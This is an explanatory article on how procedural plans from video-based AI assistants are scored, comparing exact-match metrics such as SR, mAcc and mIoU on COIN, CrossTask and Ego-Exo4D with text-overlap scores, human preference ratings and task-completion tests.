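# Human preference ratings and automatic metrics in the evaluation of procedural plans for embodied assistance

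## The planning task and the ways to score a plan

A procedural plan is an ordered list of high-level steps meant to reach a stated goal, such as cooking a dish, changing a tire or putting up a shelf. Recipes and assembly manuals are procedural plans written in advance for everyone. Computer-vision researchers are working on AI assistants that produce such plans as the user works. The assistant receives video from a camera, often one built into glasses, estimates how far the user has got, and lists the next steps. A robot could carry out the same list.

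Grading these plans is hard because people can do most household jobs in more than one way, and a plan that reads well may still leave out an essential step. Researchers have tried comparing a plan with one recorded on video, asking people which of two plans they would follow, checking whether the task gets done, and using an automatic scorer that they first tested against people's judgments. These methods can give different results for the same plan.

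### An everyday task: making a latte

Two of the main video collections in this field include making a latte. One of them, CrossTask, labels the steps with short phrases, and *Are current long-term video understanding datasets long-term?* (2023) lists six of them: add coffee, press coffee, pour water, pour espresso, steam milk, pour milk. Suppose someone has done the first three and asks what comes next. If the person in the recording followed the listed order, the recorded answer is "pour espresso, steam milk, pour milk", but steaming the milk before pouring the espresso would also make a latte.

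The steps are high-level, meaning they name a result and leave the movements to whoever carries them out. For example, "steam milk" includes holding the jug at the right angle and stopping before the milk scalds. Someone who makes coffee every morning needs only those two words, but a beginner might need more detail, and a robot needs another program to turn the words into motion.

### Visual Planning for Assistance

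*Pretrained Language Models as Visual Planners for Human Assistance* (Patel, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2023) turned this situation into a benchmark task called Visual Planning for Assistance (VPA). The model gets a short text goal, such as "build a shelf", and an untrimmed video of the user's progress so far, including irrelevant footage. It must identify which steps the video contains, without being told how many there are, and then give the next steps in order, choosing each from a closed list of actions. In the paper's shelf example, the correct answer is to sand, paint and attach the shelf. The usual tests require either the next three steps or the next four, and *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, follows that convention.

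VPA gives the model the goal in words. In an older task called procedure planning, the model sees a picture of the starting point and a picture of the finished result, and fills in the steps between them. Patel and colleagues objected that a person who needs help has no picture of the finished result. Researchers still work on procedure planning, using the same videos and the same names for the scores, so the two tasks are easy to confuse. Afham, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Energy Fields for Inference-Time Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos*, report that 39.6% of their three-step plans on CrossTask match the recording exactly. Chen and colleagues report 13.5% for three-step VPA on CrossTask. These figures cannot be used to rank the two systems, because a picture of the finished result reveals a good deal about the steps that led to it.

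Both tasks developed alongside research on predicting human behavior. *Human Action Anticipation* (Lai, Toyer and colleagues, 2024) sorts that research into seven tasks, including procedure planning. This history matters for scoring because VPA scores advice as if it were a forecast. It uses whether a plan matches what the person in the video did next as a stand-in for whether the plan would get the user to the goal. This is reasonable only to the extent that the people in the videos did the task well and in the only sensible way.

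### How a video becomes a reference plan

The recorded answer is called the reference plan or, in many papers, the ground truth. It consists of the step labels that annotators attached to a video, in chronological order. Most of the reference plans in the studies covered here come from three datasets, whose creators labeled the videos differently.

*COIN* (2019) introduced a dataset of 11,827 YouTube videos of 180 tasks in 12 domains, including vehicles, household items and dishes. Six experts in those domains browsed the videos and wrote a vocabulary of 778 step phrases, averaging just under five words each. Another expert checked every phrase. For replacing a bulb, the steps begin with removing the lampshade and end with putting it back. Three paid workers then labeled each video in turn. The first used still frames to mark where each step starts and ends and to choose its label. The second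 adjusted the result, and the third watched the video to check and refine it. The videos have an average of 3.9 labeled steps, each about 15 seconds long.

The COIN team wanted a simplified core of steps that different videos of the same task share. They chose not to take the steps from the videos' narration because it varies so much, even for the same task. The shared steps make the labels consistent, but they leave out the quantities, warnings and tips that a person following instructions might want.

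In *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos*, Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) built the CrossTask dataset from written instructions. Annotators searched the how-to website wikiHow for physical tasks with a fixed order of steps, and the researchers picked 18 primary tasks from about 7,000 candidates. They took the steps from wikiHow's summaries and corrected them by hand, since some steps were not visible actions and others combined several actions. Annotators then marked when each step happens in 2,750 YouTube videos of these tasks. CrossTask also includes 65 related tasks without this careful labeling, and planning papers generally use the 18 primary tasks.

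Each CrossTask task therefore has a standard order, but *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration* (2020) points out that the videos need not follow it. Zhukov and colleagues found that on average 31% of the listed steps do not appear in a video, either because people work differently or the video leaves something out. The reference plan follows the video, not the standard list, so if a latte video cuts away while the milk is steaming, its reference plan omits that step.

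The third dataset is Ego-Exo4D, which some papers write as EgoExo4D. In *Ego-Exo4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) recruited and filmed 740 people in 13 cities instead of collecting videos from the internet. Each participant wore camera glasses that recorded a first-person view, while four or five cameras on tripods filmed the same activity from outside. Much of the 1,286 hours of video is sport, music and dance. The activities that matter for planning are cooking, bike repair and health care, and the cooking tasks include making a coffee latte. The team gave priority to experts, who were likely to work without mistakes, but also filmed people with less skill.

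Ego-Exo4D's annotators recorded more about each step than the other two teams did. Besides a label and the start and end times, they wrote a description in ordinary language and noted whether the step was essential or optional. They also built the vocabulary as they annotated, arranging it as a tree in which broad steps are divided into finer ones. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) explains that a labelled step may therefore be a parent of smaller steps, and that some steps in the video are not required for the goal. A researcher can therefore derive several plans from one recording, coarse or fine, with or without the optional steps.

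Patel and colleagues built VPA on COIN and CrossTask because a closed set of labels makes an answer easy to check. They cut each test video at different points, so one video can yield several questions. This gave them 4,123 questions from 752 CrossTask videos and 2,011 from 1,047 COIN videos. COIN is limited by its short plans. A question that asks for four steps covers every step in an average COIN video and leaves no earlier progress for the model to look at, so such questions have to come mainly from the longer videos.

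The collections have also shrunk. Patel and colleagues used 10,475 COIN videos, and *InsTALL* (2025) uses 10,166. Deleted YouTube uploads probably explain part of the loss. So two papers that report results on COIN may have tested on slightly different sets of videos.

Language models are harder to score because they write sentences instead of labels. In *User-in-the-loop Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs for Activity Assistance*, Verghese, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of the model's sentence with the word closest in meaning from the benchmark's vocabulary. "Froth the milk", for example, should become "steam milk". If it becomes something else, a correct answer is counted as a planning error when the fault is in the conversion.

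### Four ways to score a plan

Matching the plan to the recording tests whether a model can reproduce what one person did next. This method requires few resources, is repeatable, and was still standard when Afham and colleagues published in August 2026. Papers usually report the share of exact matches and two more lenient scores, one for correct steps in the correct position and one for correct steps in any order.

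Human preference ratings measure which plan looks better to someone who might use it. Raters see two plans for the same goal, such as making a latte, and pick one without having to carry out either. Chen and colleagues set up PlannerArena to make this kind of comparison.

Checking whether the task gets done tests the plan together with the person, robot or simulated agent that carries it out. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) argues for doing this with real people and physical tasks, because tests of language models alone, or of simulated tasks, don't measure how well people carry out the steps or what they learn from the guidance.

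Automatic scorers are meant to approximate human judgments at lower cost. The usual motive is the one given in *Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration* (2025), which calls human evaluation reliable but often too slow and costly. The scorer is commonly a model judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, and its grades need to be checked against people's. *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, compared a model judge with three experts on 300 answers before relying on the judge for the rest. Some model judges still need a reference. The judge in *EgoVoice* (2026) grades an assistant's dialogue from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a professional assistant's dialogue.

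### Three meanings of "success rate"

Papers in this area define "success rate" (SR) in different ways. In VPA and procedure planning, it is the share of predicted plans that match the reference plan at every step, and no one carries out the plans. A plan with three correct steps out of four counts as a failure, as does one with all four correct steps in a different order.

In robotics and simulation, success usually means reaching the goal. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) defines a correct answer to a planning problem as any plan that obeys the rules and achieves the goal. A simulator makes this practical because it tracks every object and can check the result. It can also help judge single steps. *CoT-WAM* (2026), a paper on robot control, reads the valid next subtasks from the simulator's state without using a recorded plan.

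*Chain Of Interaction Benchmark (COIN)* (2026) is unrelated to the COIN dataset of YouTube videos. It tests robot systems on manipulation tasks and reports success rates. Some of these systems pair a planner, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, with one of three robot controllers. A run can therefore fail because the robot dropped something, even if the plan was sound, and the same planner can have a different success rate with a different controller.

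The third meaning is that a real person finished the task. Verghese and colleagues had 18 participants cook while wearing camera glasses. At various points, the participants asked the assistant for the next action and followed its advice. Any sequence of actions that produces the finished dish counts. The assistant replans as the person works, so the result reflects a series of suggestions and the person's own competence rather than one fixed list.

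The same latte plan can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. If a plan steams the milk before pouring the espresso, but the person in the video did the reverse, the plan fails by exact match. It succeeds in a simulated kitchen that checks for a finished latte, and probably with a real user too, unless the milk goes cold while the user struggles with the machine. If the video instead cuts away during the steaming, its labels omit that step. A plan that copies those labels succeeds by exact match, but a robot that followed it would pour cold milk into the espresso. A person following the same plan might steam the milk without being told. VPA also requires only three or four steps, so a plan can match perfectly and still stop well short of the goal.

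The 13.5% that Chen and colleagues report on CrossTask is the share of their planner's three-step plans that repeated the recording exactly. The share that would have worked could be much higher. A high success rate in a simulator is not a reliable forecast for people, who misread instructions, skip steps and run out of ingredients. Verghese and colleagues tested planners both on stored videos and with users, and concluded that the scores on stored videos do not indicate performance in use. It is safer to call the first measure the exact-match success rate and the other two task completion rates, and to say each time whether a person, a robot or a simulated agent did the work.

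## The case for matching a recorded plan

A recording is evidence that a plan works. Someone boiled the water, cooked the pasta and ended up with dinner, and annotators wrote down the steps in order. A rater who reads two plans on a screen can only guess which of them would turn out as well. Once the labels exist, a computer can mark answers to the more than 6,000 VPA questions in CrossTask and COIN in moments, and the same answers always get the same marks. Comparing only labels also avoids the preference a human rater might have for longer or more polished plans.

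Automatic scoring against a recorded plan makes it practical to measure how much each part of a system contributes. Afham and colleagues built a planner that tries out candidate sequences, predicts how the scene would look after each one, and keeps the sequence whose prediction most closely matches the picture of the finished result. A basic version matched 13.65% of three-step CrossTask plans exactly. Training the planner to tell right sequences from wrong ones raised this to 37.58%, and two smaller changes brought it to 39.62%. Supplying the name of the task, which the planner otherwise has to guess, raised the figure only to 41.32%, so most of the remaining failures have some other cause. Each figure required scoring the full test set, and human raters would have had to start again for each version.

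The scores also allow comparisons between papers published years apart. According to Lai and colleagues, Chang and colleagues proposed the three usual scores in 2020, and *Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos via Contextual Modeling and Model-based Policy Learning* (2021) adopted them. Afham and colleagues could therefore compare their 39.62% with the 12.18% of DDN, the first procedure planning system. They print the older results in gray because those papers did not all test in the same way.

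More than one plan can work, as researchers in the field have said since at least 2021, so matching a recorded plan can reject valid ones. This lowers all the scores, but defenders of matching can argue that the ranking may still be right because every system answers the same questions. Videos of the same task also have a lot in common. Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari (2026), in *ViterbiPlanNet*, checked how many test plans consist entirely of step-to-step transitions that also occur in the training videos. For three-step plans, the share was 97.4% on CrossTask and 90.8% on COIN. The check is lenient, since a transition counts if it occurs in even one training video. For six-step plans on COIN, the share falls to 77.0%.

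This reply fails if some systems produce valid alternatives more often than others. A planner that produces good plans different from the recorded ones would then rank below one that has learned to imitate the people in the videos. How often this happens depends on the quality of the reference plans.

### SR, mAcc and mIoU

Suppose a test has $N$ questions and each asks for $T$ steps. Let $a_{i,t}$ be the reference step at position $t$ of question $i$, and $\hat a_{i,t}$ the predicted step. Let $A_i$ and $\hat A_i$ be the sets of distinct steps in the two plans. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. As percentages, the three scores are:

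$$\text{SR}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_{i,t}=a_{i,t}\text{ for every }t\big]$$

$$\text{mAcc}=\frac{100}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_{i,t}=a_{i,t}\big]$$

$$\text{mIoU}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat A_i\cap A_i|}{|\hat A_i\cup A_i|}$$

Success rate (SR) counts only plans that match the recorded plan exactly. Mean accuracy (mAcc) gives credit for each correct step in the correct position. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) ignores position and divides the number of distinct steps found in both the predicted and recorded plans by the number found in either. *Open-Event Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2024) describes SR as the strictest and most important of the three.

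Take a reference plan of four steps: boil water, add pasta, drain, add sauce. The table scores five possible answers.

| Predicted plan | SR | mAcc | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| boil water, add pasta, drain, add sauce | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| add pasta, boil water, drain, add sauce | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| boil water, add pasta, add sauce, drain | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| boil water, add pasta, drain, add sugar | 0 | 75 | 60 |
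| fill pot, boil water, add pasta, drain | 0 | 0 | 60 |

None of the three scores can be used to tell a harmless change of order from a ruinous one. Swapping the first two steps leaves two of the four positions correct and the set of steps unchanged. The cook starts the pasta in cold water, but the meal still turns out fine. Swapping the last two steps gives the same scores, but the cook pours the sauce down the sink.

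The plan with sugar has one wrong step out of four, so its mAcc is 75%. Its mIoU is lower because the mistake both reduces the number of steps the two plans share from four to three and raises the number of different steps they contain together from four to five. The plan therefore scores higher than both swapped plans on mAcc but lower on mIoU.

The last plan in the table has no unreasonable steps, but it starts one step earlier than the recording and ends one step sooner. Every step is therefore in the wrong position, and mAcc falls to zero. *RAP* (2024) proposes an edit score that is based on the number of changes needed to turn one plan into the other and penalizes such shifts less.

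Repeated steps are also a problem for mIoU, because a set holds each step only once. If the recorded plan is "stir, pour egg, stir" and the predicted plan is "pour egg, stir, pour egg", mIoU is 100% and mAcc is 0%.

### Plans in ordinary language

A system that chooses from a closed list of labels always uses the benchmark's wording. A language model might instead write, "Bring a pot of water to the boil, tip in the spaghetti, strain it, stir in the sauce." This is the reference plan with different wording, but a program that compares the text of each step finds no match, so all three scores are zero.

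The usual remedy is to convert the wording into labels before scoring, as Verghese and colleagues did word by word. *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) replaces each whole step with the closest in meaning of CrossTask's 105 labels. If all four steps above are given the right labels, the plan gets full marks. If "strain it" is given a label for stirring, the plan gets the same scores as the plan with sugar.

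Text-overlap scores avoid the conversion by comparing the wording directly. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, counts how many of the words and short phrases in the answer also occur in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the answer's $n$-word phrases that occur in the reference, counting each phrase no more often than the reference contains it. BLEU-1 uses single words only. BLEU-4, the standard version, takes the geometric mean for phrases of one to four words:

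$$\text{BLEU-4}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference, since a very short answer could otherwise score well by including only words likely to appear in it.

On the pasta plans, the incorrect plan with sugar scores higher on BLEU-4 than a correct plan in different words. The reference has seven words. The plan with sugar shares six of them, along with most of the longer phrases, and gets a BLEU-4 of 81%. The plan that starts with "add pasta, boil water" has a perfect BLEU-1, but none of its four-word phrases occur in the reference, so its BLEU-4 is zero unless the program applies smoothing. The reworded plan shares three of its 18 words with the reference, for a BLEU-1 of 17%, and its BLEU-4 is also zero. BLEU-4 can detect a change of order, but only as a change in which words are adjacent.

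BERTScore, from 2019, was designed to handle synonyms. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The scorer pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the answer and averages these similarities to get recall $R$. It then does the same from the answer to the reference to get precision $P$, and combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. This lets "strain" match "drain". But words that are related without being interchangeable, such as "sauce" and "sugar" or "on" and "off", often get similar numbers too, so a dangerous substitution may barely lower the score. The pairing also doesn't require the steps to come in the same order. Neither BLEU nor BERTScore measures what following the steps would do to the pasta.

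BLEU still appears in work on robots. Chen and colleagues used it to test their planner, the Vision Language World Model (VLWM), on RoboVQA, a set of questions about videos of robots and people doing tasks. VLWM got a BLEU-1 of 74.2. RoboBrain, a model specialized for robotics, got 72.1, and the general-purpose GPT-4V got 32.2. Correct answers lose points when their wording differs from the reference answer, so wording may explain part of the gap between VLWM and GPT-4V, though BLEU alone can't show how much.

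### Results on Visual Planning for Assistance

VLWM has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 180,000 videos to describe each next step and what it would change, then trained it further on the VPA questions from COIN and CrossTask. They compared it with VLaMP, the planner Patel and colleagues introduced with the task, and with VidAssist, a 2024 system in which a 70-billion-parameter language model proposes and assesses steps. The table also includes a simple baseline that guesses the most common steps for the stated goal without using the video. Each cell lists SR, mAcc and mIoU in that order.

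| Test | Common-step guess | VLaMP | VidAssist | VLWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN, three steps | 10.9 / 18.0 / 24.9 | 18.3 / 39.2 / 56.6 | 21.8 / 44.4 / 64.4 | 27.9 / 50.1 / 69.3 |
| COIN, four steps | 9.1 / 16.3 / 32.2 | 9.0 / 35.2 / 54.2 | 13.8 / 38.3 / 66.3 | 19.4 / 46.7 / 74.0 |
| CrossTask, three steps | 2.4 / 8.9 / 15.5 | 10.3 / 35.3 / 44.0 | 12.0 / 36.7 / 48.9 | 13.5 / 36.4 / 48.3 |
| CrossTask, four steps | 1.5 / 7.9 / 20.5 | 4.4 / 31.7 / 43.4 | 7.4 / 31.9 / 51.6 | 7.2 / 33.6 / 51.1 |

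VLWM leads on every COIN score. With about 2,000 questions, the sampling error of a success rate near 25% is roughly one percentage point, so its six-point lead over VidAssist is very unlikely to be due to chance. On CrossTask, VidAssist leads on four of the six scores, each by less than a point, and VLWM leads on the other two, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. The gain is nearly all on COIN, though Chen and colleagues call VLWM the new state of the art on VPA. They also leave out PDPP, a 2023 planner whose developers tested it on VPA as well.

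The simple guess provides a baseline for the other results. On COIN with four steps, it matches as many plans exactly as VLaMP does, although VLaMP gets more than twice as many individual steps right. COIN's plans are short and standardized, so knowing the usual sequence for a task helps a lot. On CrossTask, the guess almost never matches a plan exactly.

### One protocol for rival planners

Results from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same test. Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari found that earlier papers on procedure planning, where the model also sees a picture of the finished result, differed in how they trained and tested their models, extracted features from the video, and computed the scores. Some methods also gave quite different results when retrained with a different random seed.

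To fix this, they used a single protocol with shared data splits and scoring code. They retrained four rival planners (PDPP, KEPP, PlanLLM and SCHEMA) and trained their own, ViterbiPlanNet, using five seeds for each. They also found and corrected a leak in PlanLLM's released code, which during testing used frames from the middle of the task that a planner isn't supposed to have.

During training, ViterbiPlanNet uses a graph of how often each step follows another in the training videos. Other planners use such graphs mostly to correct a finished plan. The table gives the exact-match success rate for three-step plans. NIV is a small dataset of 150 videos covering five tasks. The last row shows the planner that Afham and colleagues tested under the same protocol in August 2026.

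| Planner | CrossTask | COIN | NIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEPP | 34.93 ± 2.60 | 13.85 ± 7.49 | 27.56 ± 1.48 |
| PDPP | 36.73 ± 0.59 | 22.37 ± 0.57 | 26.52 ± 1.56 |
| PlanLLM | 36.84 ± 1.21 | 33.44 ± 0.15 | 30.00 ± 1.41 |
| SCHEMA | 37.24 ± 0.60 | 32.89 ± 0.61 | 26.30 ± 1.49 |
| ViterbiPlanNet | 38.45 ± 0.32 | 33.99 ± 0.23 | 32.37 ± 0.96 |
| Afham and colleagues | 39.62 ± 0.24 | 34.11 ± 0.24 | 22.46 ± 1.43 |

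Seminara and colleagues calculated the margins by repeatedly drawing five scores at random from the five they had, allowing repeats, and averaging each draw. They then took the range that held the middle 90% of those averages. The figure after the ± is the full width of that range, although readers usually expect half the width. KEPP's margin on COIN is wide enough that a paper reporting only one lucky run could have ranked KEPP well above where it belongs. The margins cover only luck in training and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test videos.

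The leading planners score similarly when the test conditions are fixed. Four of the five in the 2026 comparison are within two points of one another on CrossTask. Afham and colleagues' later planner scores 1.17 points higher than ViterbiPlanNet on CrossTask and a negligible 0.12 higher on COIN, but almost ten points lower on NIV. They suspect that their training method fails with as few videos as NIV has.

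The protocol also has gaps. MTID, with more than a billion parameters, was too large for Seminara and colleagues to retrain, so they ran ViterbiPlanNet under MTID's conditions instead. MTID scored slightly higher on three-step CrossTask plans, at 40.45% against 39.75%. Results also depend on which version of a rival is used. The retrained PDPP gets 22.37% on COIN, close to the 21.33% that *PDPP* (2023) reports for a basic model, but an improved variant in the same paper reaches 31.05%.

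### Three ways to compute mIoU

Researchers have applied the mIoU formula in at least three ways. Some early papers pooled the plans in a batch, a group of questions that the computer processes together, and compared all the predicted steps with all the reference steps. In a large enough batch, almost any step would count as correct. For example, a model that wrongly answers "steam milk" to a question about pasta gets credit if another question in the batch is about a latte, because the pooled reference then includes "steam milk".

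*PDPP* measured the effect of batch size on mIoU by scoring the same three-step CrossTask plans, all from one trained model, in batches of different sizes. The mIoU was 66.57% for plans scored individually, 75.21% in batches of four, 79.74% in batches of eight and 80.50% in batches of sixteen. The paper recommends scoring each plan separately. *Masked Temporal Interpolation Diffusion for Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (2025), which introduced MTID, follows this advice and warns that its scores may look low beside those of other papers.

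Seminara and colleagues use a third version, taken from SCHEMA, that is supposed to respect order and repetition by comparing the plans position by position. Their published numbers do not fit this description. If $m$ of a plan's $T$ positions are correct, the intersection is $m$ and the union is at least $T$, so the ratio cannot exceed $m/T$, the plan's accuracy. The average therefore cannot exceed mAcc. Yet they report an mIoU of 83.89% and an mAcc of 63.07% for ViterbiPlanNet on three-step CrossTask plans, so the code must be computing something other than a position-by-position overlap. Afham and colleagues follow the same formulation and also report mIoU above mAcc.

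In its own paper, PDPP has an SR of 37.20% and an mIoU of 66.57% on three-step CrossTask plans. Retrained under the unified protocol, it has an SR of 36.73% and an mIoU of 83.20%. Other settings changed too, but a rise of almost 17 points in mIoU with no gain in exact matches probably comes mostly from the scoring. mIoU values can be compared within one table, but comparing them across papers requires checking the code. SR and mAcc don't have this problem because pooling plans into batches does not change them.

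### Newer results from 2026

The *RECIPE* paper of May 2026 reports VPA results only for CrossTask. Seminara and colleagues trained a language model to write plans that resemble the narration of many instructional videos, and added its suggestions to those VidAssist already evaluates. Whether this improved three-step plans depends on the metric. SR rose from 8.7% to 9.3% and mAcc from 28.5% to 29.9%, but mIoU fell from 44.1% to 35.7%.

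Comparisons across papers can also easily go wrong. Chen and colleagues report 12.0% for VidAssist on the same test, while *RECIPE* reports 8.7%. The lower figure is for a version that works without training examples, so the higher one probably belongs to a version that had some. Comparing VLWM's 13.5% from one paper with VidAssist's 8.7% from the other would more than triple the gap between them, from 1.5 percentage points to 4.8.

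The *RECIPE* paper uses exact matching only for this comparison with earlier systems. Its main tests use a model judge instead, on the grounds that plans in ordinary language rule out exact matching. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSEF*, keep exact matching but loosen it. Their system receives a description of the start and the goal, along with several videos, and must return a plan and the part of a video that shows it. When several recordings answer the same question, the benchmark accepts any of them, but the system must match one in full. As a result, fewer good plans fail, but a plan that works still counts as wrong if nobody recorded it.

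## The case for asking people which plan they would follow

When several plans would work, people can often recognize a good one that isn't among the reference plans. *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the goal is to put groceries in the fridge. The reference plan, written by a crowd worker for a household simulator, was to walk to the dining room, find the food, pick it up, find the freezer, open it and drop the food. The AI planner proposed walking to the fridge, opening it, putting the groceries in and closing it. The two plans have no step in common, so a program that matches steps gives the AI plan a score of zero. Most people would still prefer the AI plan, since the reference plan uses the freezer and leaves the door open.

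A rater can choose which plan they would follow without a list of every valid plan. The rater can also notice a missing step, a vague instruction or steps in a dangerous order, and can compare plans of different lengths and wording without converting them to labels. Users' opinions also matter because an assistant can only help someone who is willing to follow its plan. A plan that most users would reject immediately is of little use, even if it matches a recording.

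The argument depends on raters knowing enough about the task. That is a reasonable assumption for groceries or pasta, but less so for specialized work. Tabassum, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *MMPlanner* that people took longer to judge plans for complex tasks such as weaving a rag rug, because judging them required knowledge of the craft.

### Why studies of language-model planners added human ratings

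In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 and similar models to plan household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home in which a character can perform 42 basic actions. The simulator could check whether a plan was executable, meaning that the character could carry out its steps. Executability is a poor guide to a plan's quality. They note that a plan that has the character wander around the house is highly executable but mostly not correct.

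The simulator couldn't check whether a plan achieved its goal because the task collection has no goal conditions, which are formal statements of what must be true at the end. *LoTa-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for robot planners, gives this as the reason work with that collection still needs human evaluation.

One automatic substitute was the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that two plans share in the same order, with or without other steps in between. For a predicted plan $P$ and a human-written plan $H$, the score is:

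$$\text{LCS score}=\frac{|\text{LCS}(P,H)|}{\max(|P|,|H|)}$$

Identical plans score 1 on the longest common subsequence (LCS) metric, but when Huang and colleagues compared different people's plans for the same task, the highest score they found was 0.489. A good plan written by a person could therefore score below 0.5 just because it differs from another person's plan. Most tasks also had only one human-written plan to compare with. For these reasons, Huang and colleagues had crowd workers judge the plans from their main methods, and used LCS only for the remaining analysis.

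Human ratings revealed a problem that executability scores did not. To make plans easier to carry out, the researchers replaced each step the model wrote with the closest action the simulator allowed. This and two related changes raised executability from 18% to 79%, but people judged the resulting plans less correct. One likely reason is that the closest allowed action doesn't always match the meaning of the original step.

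*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports a clearer conflict. When a step fails, the researchers' system gives the language model the reason, such as the character having no free hand, and prompts it for a step that would fix the problem. The researchers tested the system on 100 household tasks in VirtualHome and had five raters judge each plan in a sample as correct or incorrect. The raters saw each plan only up to the point where the character could no longer carry it out, so a plan that failed early was likely to do worse on both measures.

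The table compares the best version of CAPE with three alternatives. SayCan chooses each step by combining the probability the language model assigns it with whether the robot can do it. Re-sampling tries the model's other suggestions when one fails, without explaining the failure. All figures are percentages.

| Planner | Judged correct | Executable | LCS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 38.15 | 72.52 | 20.80 |
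| SayCan | 28.89 | 100.00 | 22.98 |
| Re-sampling | 38.89 | 76.43 | 23.45 |
| CAPE, best version | 49.63 | 96.29 | 23.47 |

SayCan scores higher than the 2022 planner on both automatic measures, but raters judged nine percentage points fewer of its plans correct. Re-sampling and CAPE have almost the same LCS score, but raters judged nearly 11 percentage points more of CAPE's plans correct. A researcher who saw only the automatic scores would have ranked SayCan above the 2022 planner and might have missed most of CAPE's advantage over re-sampling.

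The two kinds of score don't always diverge this much. Raman and colleagues also tested the planners on a four-legged robot with one arm, using six tasks in two settings. The version of CAPE with the highest LCS score (69.77%) also had the most plans judged correct (50%). SayCan had an LCS score of 41.13%, and 28.33% of its plans were judged correct. With so few tasks, this shows only that the two scores can agree.

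### Coverage, order and automatic scores

Lu and colleagues collected human ratings and automatic scores for the same planners. Their system, PLAN, looks up facts about a task in a database of everyday knowledge and adds them to the language model's instructions. They tested it on RobotHow, the household tasks used with VirtualHome, and on wikiHow articles. For each collection, crowd workers judged plans for 50 randomly chosen tasks, with three workers per example.

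The workers answered two questions about each pair of plans. The coverage question asked which plan contained more of the necessary steps, ignoring their order. The order question asked which plan could better complete the task, taking order into account, which is close to asking which plan was better overall. (These definitions come from the instructions to the workers. The paper's main text appears to swap them.) Workers could also rate the plans as tied.

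With GPT-3 as the language model, workers preferred PLAN to the planner of Huang and colleagues on both questions:

| Tasks and question | PLAN better | Tie | PLAN worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotHow, coverage | 50.00% | 23.33% | 26.67% |
| RobotHow, order | 53.33% | 23.33% | 23.33% |
| wikiHow, coverage | 75.17% | 10.74% | 14.09% |
| wikiHow, order | 72.67% | 8.67% | 18.67% |

Workers also rated from 1 to 5 whether the task could be completed with each plan "in any reasonable scenario". This wording allows for plans that differ from the reference. The next table shows these ratings and four automatic scores for the wikiHow tasks, again with GPT-3. Besides BLEU and BERTScore, the researchers used ROUGE, which counts shared words, and a score based on Word Mover's Distance (WMD), which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. Higher is better in every column. The chain-of-thought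 planner gives the model worked examples with the reasoning written out.

| Planner | Coverage | Order | BLEU | WMD | BERTScore | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.29 | 3.46 | 0.094 | 0.943 | 0.839 | 0.393 |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.21 | 3.27 | 0.116 | 0.946 | 0.842 | 0.401 |
| PLAN | 3.72 | 3.82 | 0.155 | 0.961 | 0.849 | 0.433 |

PLAN ranks first in both the human ratings and the automatic scores, but second place differs. Huang and colleagues' planner ranks above chain of thought on all four automatic scores but below it in the human ratings on both questions. The differences are small, and on RobotHow the human and automatic rankings are the same. So the automatic scores were enough to identify the clear winner here but were less dependable for ranking methods that were close.

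Agreement was much weaker for individual plans. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between WMD and the human ratings of order. For coverage, the correlations were 0.23 for BERTScore, 0.21 for ROUGE and 0.16 for BLEU. Squaring these figures shows that WMD accounts for about 10% of the variation in the order ratings, and BLEU for under 3% of the variation in the coverage ratings. Inconsistent human ratings would also lower the correlations, so the automatic scores may be somewhat better than they look. Lu and colleagues still concluded that human evaluation was "irreplaceable" for procedural planning at the time.

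Averaging a score over many plans can be useful even if the score is unreliable for each plan, because some of the errors cancel out. This explains how the same automatic scores could identify the best planner and still do badly at picking the better of two plans for a particular task. A user who needs to change a tire follows only one plan, so the errors in its score have nothing to cancel against.

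### How PlannerArena works

PlannerArena applies human comparison to plans based on video. Its model is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Chen and colleagues built PlannerArena because they considered the reference plans in existing benchmarks biased or of low quality. A comparison has four stages:

1. The researchers take a video from COIN, CrossTask or Ego-Exo4D and cut it just before the first annotated step. For Ego-Exo4D they use a camera that films the person from outside, so that nothing important is out of view.
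2. Each AI system receives this opening clip and the goal in words, and writes a plan. The general-purpose models are told to write clear, concise steps that start with a verb and include all essential information.
3. A rater watches the clip, reads the goal, and sees two of the plans side by side as Plan A and Plan B, without learning where they came from.
4. The rater selects "the plan you would prefer to follow" to reach the goal in the situation shown.

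In the paper's sample screen, the goal is to build simple floating shelves. One plan, written by Llama 4, has the user secure the shelves to their brackets, add decorations and test the stability. The rater has to decide whether such additions are helpful or a nuisance, which we can't determine by matching the plan against a recording.

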